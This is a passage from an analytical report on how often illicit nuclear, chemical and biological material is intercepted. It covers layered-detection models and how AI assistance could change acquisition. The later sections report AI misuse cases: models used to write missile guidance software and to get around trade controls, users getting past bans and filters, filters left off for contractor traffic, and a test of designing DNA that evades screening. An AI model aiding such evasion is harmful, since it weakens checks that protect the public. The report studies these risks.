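In other ways testers are more restricted than criminals. They must keep the material safe, and GAO abandoned its customs test when it could not guarantee this. They may also stop at the first sign of trouble, as GAO did when the state examiner proposed a visit in 2007, whereas a determined buyer could apply elsewhere. In 2015 regulators stopped two of GAO's three applications, but GAO still obtained a licence, so the interception rate per attempt overstates the protection against a persistent buyer.

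The choice of material probably biases the results of border tests and licensing tests in opposite directions. For its border crossings, GAO picked a common industrial source because it was strongly radioactive. HEU is harder to detect, as the 2006 crossing into Georgia showed, so tests with industrial sources probably overstate how often border monitors would detect it. CBP also keeps its covert tests within the known limits of its equipment, which has the same effect. GAO's licensing tests used Category 3 sources, which face weaker checks than the more dangerous Category 1 and 2 sources, so the results probably understate how often the system would stop someone trying to buy the more dangerous ones.

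Licensing tests are also of little use for assessing the risk from people who steal radioactive material instead of buying it. In April 2019, authorities in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a nearby mall. Checks on buyers would not have stopped him. Most of the known thieves of weapon-usable uranium were also insiders, so a good result in a licensing test would overstate the protection against theft.

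A real plot usually has to get past more than one control, so the result of any single test underestimates the overall interception rate. The tests leave out controls such as police and intelligence work, which broke up most of the known trafficking cases around the Black Sea. GAO's border teams had no criminal partners who might inform on them and did not need to find a buyer, so their crossings could not measure the chance of being caught through police or intelligence work. Estimating the overall rate requires a model that combines the chances of detection at each stage.

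## Detection probabilities in models of nuclear terrorism

Illicit material usually has to pass several detection layers, the successive points at which someone could notice it. Suppose the first layer stops a share p₁ of the transfers that reach it, the second a share p₂, and so on. If the layers work independently, then

interception rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

In theory, several weak layers can combine into a strong defence. Five layers that each stop 30% of the attempts that reach them would let through 0.7⁵, or 17%, of all attempts and stop the other 83%.

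Independence means that a plot that has escaped one layer is no more likely than any other to escape the next. But the same skills and contacts may help at every layer. In the extreme case, the same 70% of plots would escape all five, and the interception rate would be only 30%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all plots are careful and have a 10% chance of being stopped at each layer, while the other half are careless and have a 50% chance. Any one layer would still stop 30% of plots. The five together would stop 69% of plots, with rates of 97% for the careless ones and only 41% for the careful ones.

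Layers can also complement each other. Police informants tend to hear about sellers who are looking for buyers, while a border monitor may catch a courier whom no informant knows. If four layers each caught 30% of plots and overlapped as little as possible, together they could stop every plot. Covert tests of one control at a time can't show how much the layers overlap, even if they measure each layer perfectly.

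The formula also assumes that everyone takes the same route. Suppose authorities stop 90% of transfers on one route, 60% on a second and 20% on a third. If smugglers split evenly among the routes, the overall interception rate is 57%. If they all know which route is weakest and take it, the rate is 20%. In that case, raising the third route's rate to 60% would triple the overall rate, while raising the first route's from 90% to 99% would have no effect.

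### A model of container screening

In the model in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006), the US government first picks a way of testing containers. Terrorists trying to ship a nuclear weapon then respond in whatever way gives them the best chance of getting it through.

The model has eleven layers. Three come before the container enters the foreign port: a programme that certifies trusted shippers, the seal on the container, and software that flags suspicious shipments. The other eight are four kinds of test at the foreign port and the same four at the American port.

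At the time, the US tested only the containers that the software flagged, about 2–3% of the total. In the model, the highest detection probability possible under this policy is between 9.75% and 24%, depending on the shipper. Better detectors could not have raised this maximum, because a weapon in an unflagged container would not have been tested.

Wein and colleagues assumed that the seal and the software would each expose a weapon 5% of the time, so the layered formula gives the lower figure, 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. Someone who overlooked the software's role and treated the eight later tests as independent layers, each with a 30% chance of detection, would get 95%.

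Both 5% figures are guesses. Wein and colleagues say they chose the values for the early layers "somewhat arbitrarily" and tried to err on the high side. If each were 2%, the detection probability would be 4%. The model also includes a hypothetical tamper-resistant electronic seal that is assumed to work 95% of the time. With the seal, changing one assumed number moves the detection probability from under 10% to over 95%, without any testing at the ports.

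The percentages are less reliable than the main conclusion, which is that any policy of testing only flagged containers depends on how well containers are flagged, however good the tests are. In the model, extending tests to unflagged containers could make detection nearly certain, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion a year in American ports or $11 billion in foreign ones.

### Bunn's 29% over ten years

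*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) covered a whole plot, from acquiring material to detonating a bomb, and not only the stage at which containers are screened. Bunn assumed that a few groups make a few attempts, so a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten. Some earlier models had instead given every nuclear facility a fixed chance of theft, or made the risk proportional to the quantity of material.

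The table gives the values in Bunn's worked example and the evidence behind them.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able and willing to try | 2 | Judgement that there were one or two |
| Chance that a group makes a serious attempt in a given year | 30% | Three to six known attempts in 15 years, with an allowance for undetected ones |
| Theft by outsiders | 20% of attempts, 20% succeed | No confirmed terrorist attack clearly aimed at stealing material |
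| Theft by insiders | 30% of attempts, 30% succeed | Several thefts, none apparently instigated by terrorists |
| Black-market purchase | 30% of attempts, 20% succeed | Two groups tried, and no known seller of stolen material came close to a deal |
| Supply by a state | 20% of attempts, 5% succeed | No known attempt |
| Turning the material into a working bomb | 40% | Judgement |
| Delivering and detonating it | 70% | Judgement |

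Averaged over the four routes, 20% of attempts succeed in obtaining the material. Multiplying this by 40% and 70% gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. Two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, make 0.6 attempts a year between them on average, so the probability of an explosion is 3.4% per year and 29% over ten years. Bunn presents these as one plausible set of values and invites readers to substitute their own.

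None of these inputs is an interception rate. The 40% covers both moving the material to a workshop and building the bomb, and the 70% covers bringing the bomb to its target. An attempt can fail because police make an arrest, the seller is a fraud, or the bomb does not work. The model therefore implies that 94.4% of attempts fail, but it does not estimate the share that authorities stop.

The estimated number of attempts also depends on how many went undetected. From the known cases alone, Bunn calculates a 10–20% yearly chance that each group makes an attempt, and raises this to 30–40% in case many attempts went undetected. Using only the known cases would lower the ten-year probability of nuclear terrorism to between 11% and 21%.

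The next table shows how the result responds to other changes. Everything else in Bunn's example stays the same.

| Change | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Half of black-market purchases succeed | 40% |
| No black-market purchase succeeds | 21% |
| No purchase succeeds, and would-be buyers turn to insider theft | 33% |
| Every group chooses insider theft, the easiest route | 41% |
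| Chance of delivering and detonating the bomb falls to 35% | 16% |

In the fourth row, perfect policing of the black market raises the risk, which looks odd. This happens because the example assigns 30% of attempts to the black market, where purchases succeed less often than insider thefts. Groups might still try to buy there because they misjudge their chances or have no insider to recruit. But Bunn writes that terrorists will presumably choose whatever method they think most likely to work, and the fixed shares don't capture that choice.

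One of Bunn's policy examples contains an error that overstates the benefit of better counterterrorism. The policy removes 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. Bunn reports that the ten-year probability falls from 29% to 9.4%, but the calculation starts from the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The corrected figure is about 15%, so the policy halves the risk rather than cutting it to a third.

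Bunn argues for putting most effort into guarding material at its source. In the formula, halving the chance of delivery reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the chance of success for every acquisition route, so the case for prioritising source security over border controls depends on practical judgements. Governments know where their stocks are, whereas stolen material could be anywhere, and Bunn compares border detection to a football team defending its own goal line. This is persuasive for material still in storage, but better security at the source doesn't reduce the risk from material that is already missing.

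Bunn thought that already-stolen material was a small part of the black-market problem, partly because no seizure up to 2006 seemed to involve material stolen long before. The later Georgian and Moldovan seizures of uranium probably stolen in the 1990s weaken that argument, but they change the model's result only modestly. In another example, better site security halves the chance that a theft succeeds, cuts the chance that a black-market attempt succeeds by 40% and discourages a fifth of attempts, which lowers the ten-year probability to 14%. If the black market had enough already-stolen material to be unaffected, the probability would be 17%.

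### Mueller's twenty hurdles

The American political scientist John Mueller reached a far lower estimate in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (2010), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He divided a plot into 20 hurdles that terrorists must clear one after another, such as corrupting insiders without being betrayed and keeping a team of specialists together for months without arousing suspicion. If they have a 50% chance at each hurdle, the chance of clearing all 20 is less than one in a million. If they have a one in three chance at each, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

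Mueller calls the 50% chance of clearing each hurdle deliberately generous to the terrorists. Both that figure and the number of hurdles are round numbers rather than measurements. An analyst who splits one hurdle into two and assigns each a 50% chance halves the terrorists' estimated chance of success without any new information about them.

| Assumptions | Chance that the plot succeeds |
|---|---|
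| 20 hurdles, one in three at each | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 20 hurdles, 50% at each | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 hurdles, 50% at each | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 hurdles, 50% at each, with a second try at each | 1 in 315 |
| 20 hurdles, 90% at each | 12% |

The third row shows the result if the list counts every obstacle twice. Some double counting is likely, because secrecy and the loyalty of accomplices appear at several stages of Mueller's account. A group that could keep its theft secret would probably also be better at keeping its workshop secret.

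For the same reason, the hurdles are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one group in a hundred is exceptionally capable and has a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, while the rest have a 50% chance. The average chance of clearing a hurdle barely changes, but a randomly chosen group now has about a 1 in 800 chance of overall success, nearly all of it due to the exceptional groups. Dependence can also work against terrorists. If guards discover a theft at once, the search that follows makes every later step harder.

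The chain also ends at the first failure, although terrorists could retry some steps. A group that fails to recruit one machinist can approach another, but if police arrest a courier carrying the uranium, the group has probably lost it. The original calculation therefore understates the terrorists' chance of success, and the fourth row, which allows a second try at every step, overstates it.

Repeating the whole plot adds less risk at Mueller's odds than at Bunn's. Ten attempts at one in a million have a combined chance of one in 100,000, while ten attempts at Bunn's 5.6% have a 44% chance of producing at least one explosion. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who considers the threat serious, similarly argues in an article for NDU Press (2018) that a 10% yearly risk lasting 50 years would make an attack almost certain. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays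 constant for half a century and is not evidence that the yearly risk is 10%.

### Levi on defences that do not have to be perfect

Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) uses the same kind of chain to argue that defenders need to succeed at only one stage, because terrorists must succeed at all of them. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Levi argued that even a small increase in the chance of failure at each stage can reduce the total risk substantially.

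Levi's illustration has ten obstacles, and the terrorists have an 80% chance of clearing each, which gives them an 11% chance of clearing them all. If better defences lowered the 80% to 75% at every obstacle, a change too small for most covert tests to detect, the overall chance would fall by about half, to 5.6%.

Levi also expected imperfect defences to deter some groups from trying. In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of the book, Potter reports that it draws on US estimates for 2004, which gave cocaine leaving South America for the United States a 35–70% chance of arriving. A drug trafficker can accept such losses and send more, but a group with only enough uranium for one bomb might lose it all in one seizure. Several analysts have found that many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, avoid operations they expect to fail.

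This is a good reason not to dismiss a control for stopping only a third of attempts. But cocaine loss rates are a poor guide to the odds of intercepting a small nuclear package, and deterrence depends on what terrorists believe their chances are. Some groups will also persist after a setback, as Aum Shinrikyo did after two members pleaded guilty in Australia.

Stings could also raise the perceived risk. Levi preferred stings in which agents pose as sellers, because buying up material to price terrorists out of the market might attract more thieves.

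Potter finds the case for an integrated defence in Levi's book convincing, but thinks the book leaves open the main practical question of which threats are realistic. Levi wants governments to prepare for those threats instead of the worst case, but doesn't define them. A model of layered defence needs that definition because a layer that stops 50% of amateurs may stop hardly any professionals.

### What the National Academies found in 2024

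The National Academies' 2024 report on nuclear terrorism also recommended a layered defence, but its chapter on detection and smuggling describes the layers without giving a detection probability for any of them. The chapter does give coverage figures. US customs typically inspects about 3% of arriving containers, and less than 1% of containers are scanned at the foreign ports where they are loaded.

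These percentages measure how many containers are inspected, not how many illicit shipments are intercepted. If officers chose containers at random, inspecting 3% could stop at most 3% of illicit shipments. They choose mainly by algorithm, so the interception rate could be higher or lower, depending on how well the algorithm identifies dangerous shipments. In 2006, Wein and colleagues also had to guess how well it did this.

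The trusted-shipper programme has grown to more than 11,000 certified companies, which account for over half of US imports by value. Customs has too few staff to verify that these companies' security measures work. A 2007 law requires every US-bound container to be scanned before loading, but successive secretaries of homeland security have waived the requirement every two years.

The report's most important finding for a layered model is that the United States looks for incoming nuclear material almost exclusively at official entry points. Extra equipment at those points can do little about smugglers who enter elsewhere. The National Academies therefore recommended sharing more intelligence along smuggling routes and giving nuclear detection training and equipment to the federal, state, local and tribal officers who already work against other kinds of smuggling.

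For legal trade, they recommended international standards for scanning all cargo at the port of loading. They cited a study of more than 900,000 container movements at two large terminals, which found that routine scanning on arrival could be cheaper than pulling selected containers out of the stacks later. A fee of $15 per container could pay for routine scanning, while a targeted inspection cost $110 on average. With universal scanning, detection would also no longer depend on flagging, which limited it in the 2006 model, though officers would still have to interpret the images and resolve the alarms.

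### Whether explicit guesses are better than hidden ones

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, argue that nobody can meaningfully quantify the risk of nuclear terrorism. Insurers can price the risk of road accidents because they have records of many similar accidents. No terrorist group has ever detonated a nuclear bomb, and the related evidence on thefts and attempted purchases is sparse. Downes and Hobbs point out that Bunn's figures for the black market are based on the experience of two groups, neither of which obtained any material.

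They also object that these models treat terrorists like machine parts with fixed failure rates. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other attacks, such as hostage-taking and assassination. In 2008, the US National Research Council made a related criticism of bioterrorism models, which required experts to supply the probability that an adversary would choose a particular course. The council held that this probability should be an output of the analysis, not an input. Wein and colleagues partly meet this objection by calculating the terrorists' best response.

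Downes and Hobbs say that published estimates of the yearly risk range from one in three billion to more than one in two. This range somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the lowest figure is Mueller's estimate per attempt and the highest is Allison's estimate for a decade. Even among estimates per attempt, Bunn's 5.6% is about 56,000 times another of Mueller's estimates, one in a million.

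Bunn defends modelling as a way to make assumptions explicit and show where people disagree. Downes and Hobbs accept this use, provided that nobody treats the output as a forecast. Comparing Bunn's estimate with Mueller's shows how a model can locate a disagreement. Bunn assumes that 20% of attempts obtain material and that 28% of those successes end in an explosion. With the same 20%, reaching Mueller's estimate of one in a million would require only about one in 200,000 of those successes to end in an explosion. Most of the gap must therefore concern what happens after the theft or purchase, unless acquisition is vastly harder than Bunn thinks.

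Experts disagree about whether a group could build a nuclear bomb without a state's help. Mueller cites two physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory who concluded that it could hardly do so. Potter cites the National Research Council's view that a crude uranium weapon would not require such help. A better estimate of the interception rate would not settle this dispute.

Assessments without numbers also contain guesses. Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (NTI, 2025) names five developments that are making the threat worse, including renewed interest among extremist groups, more state support for armed groups, and the spread of nuclear power to new countries. In Bunn's model, these three could mean more groups, a better chance of success, and more places to steal from. Roecker gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the risk has risen by a tenth or tripled, or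 which development matters most.

Some analysts think the exact probability hardly matters. Lewis noted in *More Nuclear Terrorism* that Levi and Allison both set the exact figure aside when they debated how likely an attack was. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), Allison called the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood relatively insignificant for deciding how to respond.

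That is reasonable if the only decision is whether to act, but governments also have to decide how much to spend. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% risk over a decade has an expected loss of $40 billion, and a 20% risk $800 billion. Mueller's one-in-a-million chance per attempt, combined with Bunn's six attempts per decade, gives an expected loss of about $23 million, which would pay for very few border monitors.

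## Whether AI assistance would change how much is caught

An AI system could help someone acquire weapons goods by answering technical questions, finding suppliers or drafting paperwork. This could change how many people try, what share of them authorities stop, or both. The effect on completed transfers follows from

expected successes = attempts × (1 − interception rate)

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected number of successful transfers at any fixed interception rate. The effect of a fall in the rate depends on the starting rate, as the table shows for 100 attempts.

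| Rate before | Rate after | Successes before | Successes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80 | 90 | Up by an eighth |
| 50% | 40% | 50 | 60 | Up by a fifth |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 10 | Doubled |
| 99% | 94% | 1 | 6 | Six times as many |

If a control stops few transfers, weakening it would let few more through, but a rise in attempts would be harder to offset. If attempts doubled, authorities who stop 20% of transfers would have to stop 60% to keep the number that get through the same, while those who stop 90% would only have to stop 95%.

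Records of past transfers rarely show which row applies. For the centrifuge parts sent to Libya, the interception rate ranged from 14% to 83%, depending on what counted as one attempt.

After a completed transfer, the buyer must still turn the goods into a weapon. Suppose authorities stop 80 of 100 attempts, and one in 20 of the successful buyers can do this, resulting in one weapon. If AI advice raised that share to one in five, there would be four weapons, and authorities would have to stop 95% of attempts to get back to one. AI could therefore make material controls more important without changing how well they work.

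### Where developers rely on material controls

AI companies assess weapons risks before they release a powerful new model, and publish the results in system cards and risk reports. In these assessments, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has relied on material controls most openly for nuclear weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic analysed chemical and biological weapons but set aside nuclear and radiological ones, which it called "more bottlenecked by access to materials". It did not estimate how often people obtain these materials despite the controls, though it said it was working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

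The argument is reasonable for a nuclear bomb, because few sites hold weapon-usable material and the known seizures add up to less than one bomb's worth. It is weaker for a dirty bomb, because thousands of hospitals and firms use radioactive sources, and GAO's investigators bought dangerous ones in two of three attempts.

Anthropic's argument about chemical weapons depends on detection. It expected that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give authorities chances to notice. If each attack had a 10% chance of exposing the group, ten attacks would have a 65% chance of exposing it. But exposure helps only if police act on it, and Japanese police had traced Aum Shinrikyo's chemical purchases well before the group attacked the Tokyo subway.

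A more recent document, the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, leaves material controls out of its summary of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic cannot rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons, so it treats the model as if it could. It still considers the risk low because of its own safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

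In a June 2025 post that the blog sunilm10 (2025) reproduced, OpenAI wrote that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained an obstacle to biological weapons, but not an absolute one. At the time, the company was warning that its next models might help people with no scientific background make dangerous agents (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's more recent GPT-6 Astra is still at the "High" level for biological and chemical risk, one below the top, according to Notebookcheck.

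According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, "some experts" argue that material barriers matter because novices still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The review presents this as a judgement and gives no measured failure rates. It says measurements are scarce because a realistic study of weapons acquisition could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers usually test harmless substitutes.

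Developers and reviewers therefore agree that obtaining materials is difficult, but none of these assessments quantifies the difficulty. This gap matters more for Anthropic's decision to set nuclear weapons aside than for its chemical and biological assessment, which depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

### Planning on paper and obtaining goods

Researchers measure the effect of AI assistance with "uplift" trials, which usually compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In the trial closest to acquisition, from Anthropic, participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

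| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that stronger safeguards would be called for if participants using the model scored 2.8 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio for Opus 4 was lower, but the margin of error in its score means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3, even if the internet-only score is exactly right. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

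"Acquiring" a weapon here covers the whole process of producing one, not only buying the ingredients. Nobody in the trial ordered anything, so the trial can't show whether a supplier would have refused or a customs officer would have noticed. The International AI Safety Report describes what appears to be the same trial as a "real-world uplift study", which could mislead readers.

A later, smaller trial is even harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much two rival AI models, Beam and Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. It concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the sample was small, one result was an extreme outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Such a trial could easily miss a real effect. The report also notes that the trial did not cover access to materials or equipment.

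Help on paper may not carry over to physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two contrasting studies:

- In a randomised study of 153 people, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with AI made slightly more progress on intermediate steps.
- In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

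Buying controlled goods probably lies somewhere between the two. Finding a supplier and writing to it are computer tasks, which AI models do well. But they could not do other steps, such as providing the office that a state examiner wanted to visit in GAO's 2007 test. The laboratory study used models that are now more than a year old, so newer ones might help more.

Uplift trials can easily understate the effect of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants in the internet-only group may use a chatbot in the evening. Either would raise that group's scores and make AI look less useful. Poorly motivated participants are another problem, because a terrorist would presumably try harder than a paid volunteer.

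*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), another proposed standard, lists "resource acquisition" among the steps that evaluators should consider. It requires them to test only some of those steps, depending on the weapon, so an evaluation could apparently meet the standard without testing acquisition.

Researchers could test the effect of AI assistance directly with covert purchases like GAO's. Authorised testers would try to buy harmless stand-ins for controlled goods, half the testers with help from an AI model and half without, and researchers would compare how often suppliers and officials stopped each group. The test would need to be much larger than GAO's, with about 80 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the interception rate from 80% to 60%.

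### Why authorities might catch a smaller share

Many known smugglers were caught through their own mistakes, and AI advice might prevent some of those mistakes. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed found that it was very strong at high-level tasks such as logistics, but that its plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten. Users with relevant knowledge caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The advice may therefore help novices least, even though they make the most mistakes.

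AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a plot and could inform the police, as the businessman in the Kirovo-Chepetsk uranium case did. If each person who learns of a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 65% with ten people and 34% with four.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude instead of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a different role, as a manager would with a team. This case involves conventional weapons and software, but it suggests that AI can already replace some of the staff who might have become informants.

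AI can replace only some of the people involved in smuggling. Stolen uranium still has to come from someone who has it, and the other party to the deal may be an informant or undercover officer. Smugglers have usually been caught while looking for a buyer, and AI would reduce that risk much less than it would reduce the need for technical staff.

### Why authorities might catch a larger share

If AI encourages people who would not otherwise have tried, many of them may be incompetent. Suppose authorities stop 60 of 100 attempts a year. AI then leads to another 100 attempts by less capable people, and authorities stop 90 of those.

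| | Attempts | Stopped | Interception rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Newcomers | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| After | 200 | 150 | 75% | 50 |

In this example, the interception rate would rise from 60% to 75%, and seizures would rise from 60 to 150. Enforcement would appear to have improved greatly, but successful transfers would also have increased, from 40 to 50. Some of the ten extra buyers might lack the skill to use what they obtained, unless AI helped them with that too.

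Customs services and suppliers can also use AI. It might help officers choose which containers to open, or help a supplier notice that a customer's orders do not fit its stated business. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. The argument is sensible, but it does not show how many more illicit orders AI would catch.

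The rarity of illicit shipments would make it difficult for AI tools to increase how much is caught. If one shipment in a million is illicit and a tool wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones, officers would have about 10,000 false alarms for every illicit shipment. Better targeting would also bring only modest gains where the interception rate is low. For example, doubling the rate from 6% to 12% would cut successful transfers by about 6%.

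AI companies could also provide a new way to detect plots, because a model that runs on a company's computers can leave a record of everything the user asks, whereas an accomplice may keep quiet. The company can search these records, ban the user and tell the police, but only if it keeps the records and recognises what it sees. This does not work if the plotter runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computer. The International AI Safety Report makes this point about cyberattacks, and it applies equally to weapons.

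### Account bans as an enforcement record

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse is an early example of a new kind of enforcement record. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases related to conventional weapons and five involving biological research. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

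In one case of illicit procurement, a user in Russia, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to seek dual-use goods, probably for government and defence customers. The user's briefings described the work as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because requests for price quotes and tender documents seemed "individually mundane". A customs officer looking at one shipment has the same difficulty, but an AI company can sometimes see many of a buyer's requests together.

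The ban took away the buyer's assistant but may not have intercepted any goods. Anthropic does not report that anyone stopped a shipment, and the user had described at least one order as already sent. Banned users can also return or use something else. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that served virologists, the operator regained access within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

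Counting banned accounts does not give the number of people involved. Anthropic linked nine accounts to one Russian group working on military drones, though the group had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. In another case, a single account passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Ten banned accounts could therefore belong to one group or serve more than a hundred customers.

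A case Anthropic reports may not involve any wrongdoing. Anthropic says it does not assert harmful intent by the scientists in its biological cases, and it banned several accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of these efforts are hard to judge, like the IAEA's Group II incidents.

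The record also leaves out an unknown amount of misuse, including misuse that Anthropic missed, misuse of other companies' models, and misuse of models that people run themselves. The published cases can't be used to estimate that amount, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and says they are not typical.

Anthropic's own coverage has had gaps. In its February risk report, the company said it had given less priority to searching past conversations for attempts to get around its filters, because it had not found the results useful enough. In August it disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 contractors produced around 133 million exchanges this way. Most of them probably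 had no interest in weapons, but a lack of blocked requests from this group would not be evidence of that.

The February report rated the risk of chemical and biological catastrophe "very low" while that gap was open. Anthropic changed that rating to "low" in August, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Trends in bans will be as hard to interpret as trends in seizures. Only one of the September cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, and it concerned copying a model's abilities. This could mean that stronger safeguards deterred misuse, that dangerous users chose easier models, or that they were better at avoiding notice. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since filters on the stronger models confined one influenza researcher to weaker ones.

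AI companies can run large numbers of tests more cheaply than customs services can. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a general way past its filters, and more than 100 took part in an average month. If the company published how many attempts the researchers made and how many the filters stopped, outsiders could estimate an interception rate for the filters. That rate would apply to skilled testers asking a fixed set of eight questions, not to ordinary users. Companies could also publish how many accounts they examined, how many they banned for each reason, and how often police later found an attempt to obtain goods, which would make bans more informative.

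### Nuclear, chemical and biological goods

Past interception rates apply best to AI-assisted smuggling when the cargo is nuclear material, though the rates themselves are very uncertain. AI advice does not create highly enriched uranium, and a radiation monitor responds to a package's contents however the shipment was planned. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts nuclear threats, which governments can limit by controlling fissile material, with biological threats, which start from substances that are abundant in nature.

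Most known nuclear smugglers were sellers, while someone who turns to AI for help with a bomb is more likely to be a buyer. There is little basis for estimating how often police stop buyers. AI could also increase the number of buyers by convincing more people that they could use the material. This prospect concerns specialists enough that more than 100 of them met in California in April 2026 to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

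Past rates are a poorer guide for chemicals and dual-use equipment. Illicit buyers depend on correspondence, quotations and paperwork, which AI can produce easily. Iraq had a large purchasing organisation for this work, and a small group might now manage some of it with a chatbot. Interception rates for small groups could therefore fall towards those for states, although a group would still need money and somewhere to receive the goods.

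The interception rate without AI may already be low for some chemicals, as the unlicensed Belgian exports to Syria suggest. Where controls are that weak, AI can hardly reduce the rate further, and any harm from AI would come from more attempts or more capable buyers. The International AI Safety Report notes that chemical risks have received fewer evaluations than biological ones.

There are too few records of past biological smugglers to estimate an interception rate. For synthetic DNA, tests offer a substitute, but the measured rates range from about 5% for suppliers to over 95% for screening software. If AI helped buyers get a small additional share of orders past a supplier that stops 95%, it could double their successes, but it would make almost no difference at a supplier that stops 5%, where most orders already get through. Extending screening to suppliers that do not yet screen orders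 would therefore probably matter more at first than slightly improving the best software.

Anthropic has tested whether its models could design DNA fragments that would get past screening and still work. One of them, Mythos 5.1, met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. The test also involved no real orders, so it did not measure how often a supplier would stop one.

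Controls on materials protect best against people who have no legitimate access to them. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter state programmes. Anthropic's cases fit this distinction. The influenza researcher's group probably already had the virus, and another user's grant application described access to a high-containment laboratory. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Some of those attackers would already have the materials they needed, so there would be no illicit transfer to intercept.
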